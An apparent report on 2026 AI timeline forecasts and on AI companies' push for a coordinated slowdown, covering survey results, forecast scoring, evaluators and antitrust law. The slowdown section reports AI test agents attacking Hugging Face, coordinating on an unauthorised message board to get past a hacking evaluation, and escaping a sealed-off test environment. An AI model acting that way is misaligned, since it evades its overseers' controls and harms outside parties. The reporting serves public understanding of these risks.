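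## Expert panels, superforecasters and the record of past forecasts

The AI Futures Project's forecasts come from a few people who share a model. Surveys of hundreds of forecasters cover a wider range of views, and many of their short-term predictions can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey designed to track how those views change.

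### The panel and its questions

LEAP began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years, with new questions roughly every month. The panel has 339 experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

Not every LEAP participant answers every survey. *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 97 researchers from policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry, so most do not build AI for a living.

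Some questions have a public answer, such as the best score on a benchmark by a certain date. Others have no agreed test, so the Institute asks panelists to predict what the panel itself will say later. These answers are easy to misread. In the summer of 2025 the Institute asked what share of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average expert's answer was 23%, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could give that answer while being certain that most of the panel would not choose "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

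### The spring 2026 answers

The Institute ran the wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and published it on 2 June. It asked panelists about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas. Under the Institute's definition, an AGI system must be on public sale and outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. They then gave a date, assuming this would happen.

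The table combines those answers with others from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Median date for AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Median date for an 80% time horizon of 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
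| AI's expected impact by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| AI's expected impact by 2040, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

The experts' even-odds date for AGI is later than 2050, because their median chance of AGI arriving before 2100 was 80%. Combining the two answers gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, since a group's combined medians need not match any one person's view. The definition also pushes the date back, because an AI company could have such a system for some time before it went on sale at that price and most of the panel agreed it was AGI.

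The last two rows cover only people who answered both times. They use a scale from the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Superforecasters moved up the most, almost to the experts' level. But 74% of people stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point.

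The time-horizon answers were soon out of date. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, nearly as long as the experts had forecast for the end of the year.

The experts' figure of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every seven months, in line with METR's long-run trend. If the horizon had doubled every 105 days, as METR's more recent figures suggest, it would have reached about 8 hours by the end of the year. The experts' median for 8 hours was 2030, so as a group they expected only slightly more than one doubling in the three or four years after 2026. Either they thought progress was about to slow sharply, or many of them did not work out what their answers implied.

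### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score. If *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is (*p* − *o*)². A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025, so the scores are:

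Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955  
Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

If AI had failed, both groups would have scored below 0.01. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying so, and a worse 0.30 by rounding it down to zero.

Calibration is a separate quality. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, so a single surprise like the Olympiad result can't show that someone is badly calibrated. A calibrated forecast also isn't necessarily useful. Someone who answered "30%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated if 30% of the events happened, even with no idea which ones would.

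Participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI on three other tests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the four AI results that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. All four results came from the same burst of progress in language models, so the errors were not independent. Participants overestimated progress in clean hydrogen, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, and it cost $7.50.

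Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did worse than a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual, but still did not beat the formula. The tournament took place before ChatGPT existed, but later forecasters have also had trouble beating the trend.

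### One-year and two-year forecasts since 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, predicting where AI would be at the end of that year. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, so they were much more bullish than most experts. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

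| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
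| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, though FrontierMath was easier to forecast because OpenAI's o3 had already raised the score to 24% around the time of the survey. Respondents were furthest off on revenue. Many assumed it would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold from its true level at the end of 2024.

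They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

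The LEAP panel's forecasts were further off. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including some Todd made as a panelist. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel predicted. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the average forecast, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July.

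Todd blames two habits for these errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new ones in case the speedup did not last. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as tiny, although on the steep early part of the benchmark's curve it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. LEAP's experts did better in 2025, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. That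 forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But someone who expected a solution in 2039 could get the same score as someone who expected it in 2026, and the difference would matter a great deal to a government planning a slowdown. Todd had given only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

The forecasts that predicted progress too early came mainly from company leaders and the AI 2027 scenario. Todd's rule of thumb is that what chief executives promised within six months took six to eighteen months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists failed predictions, including Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site tracks only the "loudest" forecasts, so its count of one success in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

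None of this shows that people who expect AGI soon are right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the one-year questions than those who expected them later, though the difference was not statistically significant. The results of the 2022 tournament showed no link between short-term accuracy and views about long-term dangers.

### Why the methods give dates decades apart

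Forecasters who use other methods get a wide range of dates.

| Method | Central date | What the forecasters were dating |
|---|---:|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | Machines that beat people at every task |
| The same survey | 2116 | Full automation of labour |
| Metaculus forecasting site, early 2026 | About 2033 | AGI, by the site's own test |
| Ajeya Cotra's computation model, 2020 | About 2050 | AI that transforms the economy |
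| Computation models with updated trends | About 2030 | Similar |

The survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. Its two dates are 69 years apart, although the same researchers gave both. Sarma and colleagues say part of the gap exists because full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but they add that wording alone can move an answer by ten to fifteen years. A similar survey a year earlier produced the dates 2060 and 2164.

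Forecasting sites and prediction markets need a question that someone can settle, so they use a narrow, concrete test for AGI. Narrow tests are easier to pass, and Sarma and colleagues think this makes the forecast dates earlier. Markets react to news faster than yearly surveys, and Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions. But people rarely want to tie up money in a bet for decades, and when few people trade, one rich participant can move the price.

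Computation models have a different weakness, because they rely on estimates of the brain's computing capacity that differ by factors of many thousands. Cotra, for example, estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, then when developers could afford that much. Errors in the brain estimate matter less when effective compute grows quickly. A thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by ten years if effective compute doubles every year, but by only two if it grows 28-fold a year, as Lifland estimated for recent years, and continues at that rate.

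These technical differences stem from a disagreement about AI itself. Some forecasters think that more computation and gradual improvements to current methods will be enough. Others expect developers to need new ideas, perhaps to give AI a better grasp of cause and effect, and trend lines do not show when those ideas will come. A third group accepts that capable AI may come soon but expects companies to take decades to reorganise around it.

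80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five groups of forecasters and found that all had moved their dates earlier but none seemed especially reliable. AGI has not happened yet, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. An older study of 95 AI predictions, cited by Sarma and colleagues, found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. The forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction.

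### The spread in late 2026

By late November 2026, several well-known people expected AI to reach human level or beyond within two or three years, though they meant different things by this.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets one of the lowest bars for AGI. His "minimal AGI" can do the mental tasks that most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected "full AGI", which could also match the greatest human achievements in science and art, three to six years later. On 25 November, Legg raised his estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). If minimal AGI arrived in 2027, Legg's earlier gap would put full AGI between 2030 and 2033. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, now expects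 AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Hassabis means something closer to Legg's full AGI.

The forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) links such changes to fears of recursive self-improvement.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had doubted that AI models would soon learn on the job as people do, and earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for his new forecast was the speed of progress in mathematics.

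Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, is more sceptical. In a debate on 27 November, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. According to Epoch AI, one reason Erdil expects later dates than Lifland is that Erdil considers benchmarks a poorer guide to how close human-level AI is.

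Erdil's median is 2040, but a government that accepted the forecast would still have good reason to hurry. If an intelligence explosion would soon lead to full automation, Erdil puts about ten percentage points of probability on each of the next two years and about two and a half on each year from 2029 to 2040.

The LEAP panel's most recent answers on AGI came before both METR's assessment of Anthropic and the Navier–Stokes result. The panel's forecast of 2050 may have changed since then, and comparing it directly with the November forecasts would exaggerate the disagreement.

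### Whether the revisions are independent

The earlier dates from Patel, Sentinel, Legg and the AI Futures Project were all announced or reported within three weeks of METR's assessment on 5 November. All four had also watched AI solve famous mathematical problems that autumn. If they were responding to the same news, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks.

Suppose someone gives superhuman AI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, then reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if it will arrive by then as if it won't. Their estimate should rise to 50%. If four other people read the same report and announce the same change, their announcements add almost no new evidence. Someone who mistakenly treated all five changes as separate evidence would multiply the odds by three five times and reach about 99%.

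Sarma and colleagues are not quite consistent about how much weight to give the shift towards earlier dates. They call it a stronger signal because independent methods agree on it, but they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, which can lead them into the same errors.

In 2025, forecasters moved together in the other direction, toward later dates. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged AGI before 2029 "substantially less likely" in light of that year's models. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that three of the AI Futures Project's forecasters also moved to later dates in 2025, and that two of them reversed course in 2026. In principle, forecasters who expect to revise in a particular direction should do so immediately, so the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable.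 The reversal in 2026 suggests that these forecasters were reacting strongly to each year's models, and some of November's changes may be overreactions too.

The agreement is still some evidence. Each person had to decide whether METR's heavily redacted evidence was believable, and a serious flaw in it might have kept some of them from agreeing. Legg's forecast is also unusual because it has barely changed in 25 years, so it can't be a reaction to this autumn's news. The AI Futures Project notes that in about 2000 Legg was already predicting AGI in the late 2020s, based on trends in computing power. Many other forecasts from that period were wrong, however.

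### What benchmarks and mathematics leave open

Patel's argument depends on whether AI will advance in AI research as it has in mathematics. The results in mathematics weaken the common objection that AI can solve hard problems with known answers but is far from having new ideas. Todd had expected a larger gap between the two, but AI crossed it quickly.

But mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check many proofs, and a wrong idea wastes only the computation used to try it, whereas testing an idea in AI research can take a large share of a company's chips for weeks. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, whose tasks are tidy, give quick feedback and rarely run in parallel, unlike work on a real system with millions of lines of code.

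Researchers also need to judge which ideas are likely to work. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on this using 4,760 scientific advances from 2024 to early 2026, asking about advances that came after the models' training data ended. Given four choices, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the method that had led to an advance 79% of the time. But when asked whether an advance would happen at all, it was right 49% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. Its predicted dates were typically six and a half months too late, so it underestimated progress, as people do. GPT-5.4 is several versions behind OpenAI's best model, and newer models may judge better.

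Averages across many tasks can hide this kind of weakness. As Sarma and colleagues point out, an AI that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to general ability or very far from it, depending on which fields make up the other 20%.

For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked experts and superforecasters what evidence would persuade them that AI was about to speed up its own development. Both groups agreed that they would learn little from AI beating people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many already expected it by 2027. Even if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median expert would give only a 20.5% chance of a threefold acceleration, and the median superforecaster 18%. By METR's estimate, AI had already helped Anthropic roughly double its pace by October 2026, before it could make major contributions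 on its own, so anyone waiting for AI to win at month-long projects would have missed that acceleration.

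## The AI companies' call for a coordinated slowdown

In 2026, while forecasters were revising their dates, the leading AI companies began asking for help to slow down. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks from technology, had already called on all AI laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no laboratory paused (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026).

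Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that developers could not have used the extra time well, because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent. He compares using them to study alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but a slowdown also needs inspection methods and legal permission. The companies now say they lack both, and governments could have worked on them in 2023.

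### From a broken-off promise to a public appeal

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its binding commitment to unilaterally pause training if its models' abilities outstripped its safety controls, according to FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*. It replaced the commitment with a framework that it called nonbinding and expected to change.

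By June, Anthropic was describing a pause that depended on its rivals pausing too. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay that Fortune (2026) attributes to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, warned that AI might soon design and train its own successors. Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Scientific American quoted it, which was less than the industrywide pause Fortune reported the essay as urging. Anthropic expected to slow or pause only if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause would need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

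Employees made the next appeal on 28 July in a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which soon had more than 1,200 signatures. It called on the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signers wanted "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

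An early copy of the list, which akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic (nearly half), 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Senior executives also signed, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

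In the same month, AI agents from an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and found that the attack was far larger than earlier accounts, which had mentioned one or two agents. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 took part over six days. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files about how to get past a hacking evaluation.

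Amodei published his essay on 12 September and gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. It did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He did not show how he arrived at that time range. The incident is better evidence that many agents can pursue a goal nobody gave them than of how much damage they could do a year later.

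Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. According to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have. Training would continue. He thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment.

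| Step | Who has to act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier AI company | Give outside assessors continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models and of the training process |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democratic countries, with government support for the legally difficult parts | Set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress |
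| Global coordination | The United States and other democratic governments | Try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance |

The steps do not have to happen strictly in order, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others. A company can admit evaluators without anyone else's agreement, so Anthropic committed to that step immediately and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. Limits on progress require competitors to agree. They also require the evaluators, because no company could rely on a limit that nobody was checking.

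### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR staff this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions.

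Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited publication rights than METR.

Redactions made METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed hard for outsiders to check. But METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, so readers could see where the gaps were.

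Redaction would be less of a problem for a pacing agreement, because a rival would mainly need to know whether Anthropic was keeping to a limit. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, so it could probably report a clear violation without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. But if the limit were vague, evaluators would have to explain their judgement, and they might need the redacted evidence to do it.

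On the day Amodei's essay was published, Altman promised that OpenAI would "do the same" as Anthropic, according to Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Long delays would make the assessments much less useful for policing a limit on fast-moving research.

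Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the comparison fails because bank supervisors are backed by a government that can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a criticism, but it cannot fine Anthropic or stop a training run. Evaluators could still help companies trust one another's promises, but someone else would have to enforce those promises.

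### Why a company might refuse to slow alone

A company may prefer a joint slowdown to a race but still choose to race rather than slow down alone. Anthropic argued in June that if it paused by itself, another company would become the front-runner and the world would be no better at deciding what to do. If the new leader were less careful, everyone could be less safe. Each company can reason this way about its competitors, particularly if it believes it is the most careful.

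Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep racing even if it knew its rivals had slowed, so an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections. Anthropic described an easier problem, in which it would slow down once it could see that the others had. But Felstead warns that companies would have huge incentives to break an agreement and gain market power, so an agreement that relied on goodwill would be risky.

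The usual reply is that a company that believes its product could be catastrophic should simply stop. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) doubts that coordination is as hard as people suppose. She notes that four of the people apparently giving in to an unstoppable arms race themselves say that AI is a huge and imminent risk. The leaders of a few companies have far more power to change course than an ordinary citizen does.

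The delay one company could cause by stopping depends on its lead. If the leader is three months ahead when it stops, the frontier stops advancing for about three months, until the next company catches up. The delay might be longer if rivals had been copying the leader or racing to keep up with it, but a single company could not delay the frontier by the year or two that Amodei wants unless it was a year or two ahead. A company with a three-month lead could also slow down by nearly three months and still be first, so the fear of losing the lead is a better argument against stopping altogether than against slowing a little.

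Companies sometimes pause on their own for specific reasons. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August while it tightened security, and Fortune reported in September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a sealed-off test environment. Such pauses last until the company thinks it has fixed the problem, so they set it back much less than an open-ended halt would.

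Amodei's position has moved since the June essay, in which Anthropic expected to join a temporary pause if its rivals did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Its rivals could carry on even then, so he cannot object to stopping only because stopping alone would be futile, and must also believe that the risk is acceptable.

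The November essay proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. As a first step towards the speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026) adds in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic is delaying its next model's pretraining (the first main stage of training) by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

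A 14-day wait sets research back by less than 14 days, because researchers can go on using the previous model. If the new model would make research *r* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days costs this many days of work at the new speed:

*w* × (1 − 1/*r*)

If *r* is 2, which is probably generous for a single generation, the 14-day wait delays development by seven days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Over six generations, Anthropic's voluntary wait would delay development by about six weeks, and a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by six to nine months. Even the legal wait would fall short of an extra year, so most of the slowdown would have to come from Amodei's fifth principle.

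### The antitrust problem

Companies that trusted one another might still break the law by agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, under the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements among competitors to limit output are a standard example. Felstead argues that a joint pause could look like one, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

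Safety might not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat frontier AI more leniently, since its risks could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company that tested this in court would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

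The legal risk depends on how companies design the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still delay another company's work. Commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause more likely to last, but they would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

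Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies' leaders agreed to slow development when they publicly endorsed the essay, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

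The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, since supporting an essay is very different from signing a contract with a limit and a date. A signed pact would make their case much stronger. Company lawyers now know that customers will sue within a week over statements of support alone.

Amodei had expected legal trouble and asked the US government to mediate discussions between the companies "or at least enable" them through a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. The two may have meant different kinds of work. OpenAI can let evaluators in or improve its security without consulting Anthropic, and neither step limits what the companies produce. A shared cap on the speed of progress would be much closer to the agreements that courts condemn.

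Others doubt that the companies should get a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, but suggests that federal agencies explain when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. The agencies have already opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors.

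Guidance could come fairly quickly, but it would not stop state attorneys general or private customers from suing. Felstead considers a law from Congress the cleanest solution, but also the least likely in the near term. If a statute required every developer to stop at a given capability threshold, a company that obeyed it would not be conspiring with anyone.

### Critics of the appeal

Some critics think the call mainly serves the companies' own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale, which went ahead in November. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that slowing the frontier protects the companies already there from competitors.

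The charge fits some kinds of rule better than others. A limit that applied only at the frontier would weaken the leaders' position by letting others catch up. Anthropic also supported a California law, SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But if leading companies helped write a limit, they could set it at a level that barely restricted them. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the 14-day wait and the pretraining delay, so investors do not seem to have expected the measures to hurt its business.

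Other critics object to restraint itself. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), a writer for the technology newsletter Stratechery finds the idea of a national or global regime to regulate intelligence so off-putting that they would "rather roll the dice", and adds that "surviving isn't everything". Better inspections would not answer this objection, because it is about how much freedom is worth.

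A slowdown could also delay medical advances. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, a year's delay would mean many deaths that earlier cures could have prevented. The case for pacing therefore depends on it reducing the chance of a catastrophe by enough to outweigh those deaths. Amodei expects progress to "still seem fast", but he does not estimate how much later the cures would come.

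Critics on the safety side think the companies are offering far too little. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organisers also cite its February decision to drop unilateral pause commitments. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The list is therefore better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for any particular slowdown.

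Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. He thinks the only safe course is to stop the car.

Amodei's defence is that a leading company can start a "race to the top". If Anthropic adopts a safety practice and job candidates say they chose Anthropic for that reason, other companies copy the practice. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, made within a day of Anthropic's, fits this account. But admitting a few evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with giving up months of progress, so OpenAI's promise is weak evidence that rivals would copy a slowdown.

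Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence, and considers even the safety standards at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. These concessions weaken the case for staying in front. Mowshowitz nevertheless supports much of what Amodei wants from Congress, and agrees that a federal safety law should let states pass stricter laws and should not protect AI companies from liability.

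## The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Amodei and the employees who signed the July statement wanted the US government to make a joint slowdown possible. The government's main response so far has been the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to check their own safety controls, but they did not agree to limit how fast they develop AI.

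The accord's name is confusing because "superintelligence" usually means AI that surpasses the best human minds. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, so the new term covers even a simple chatbot. If Congress wrote the new term into law, as Trump also asked, any ban on superintelligence would need its own definition, or it would cover all AI. Some agencies were still using "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

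### What the companies promised

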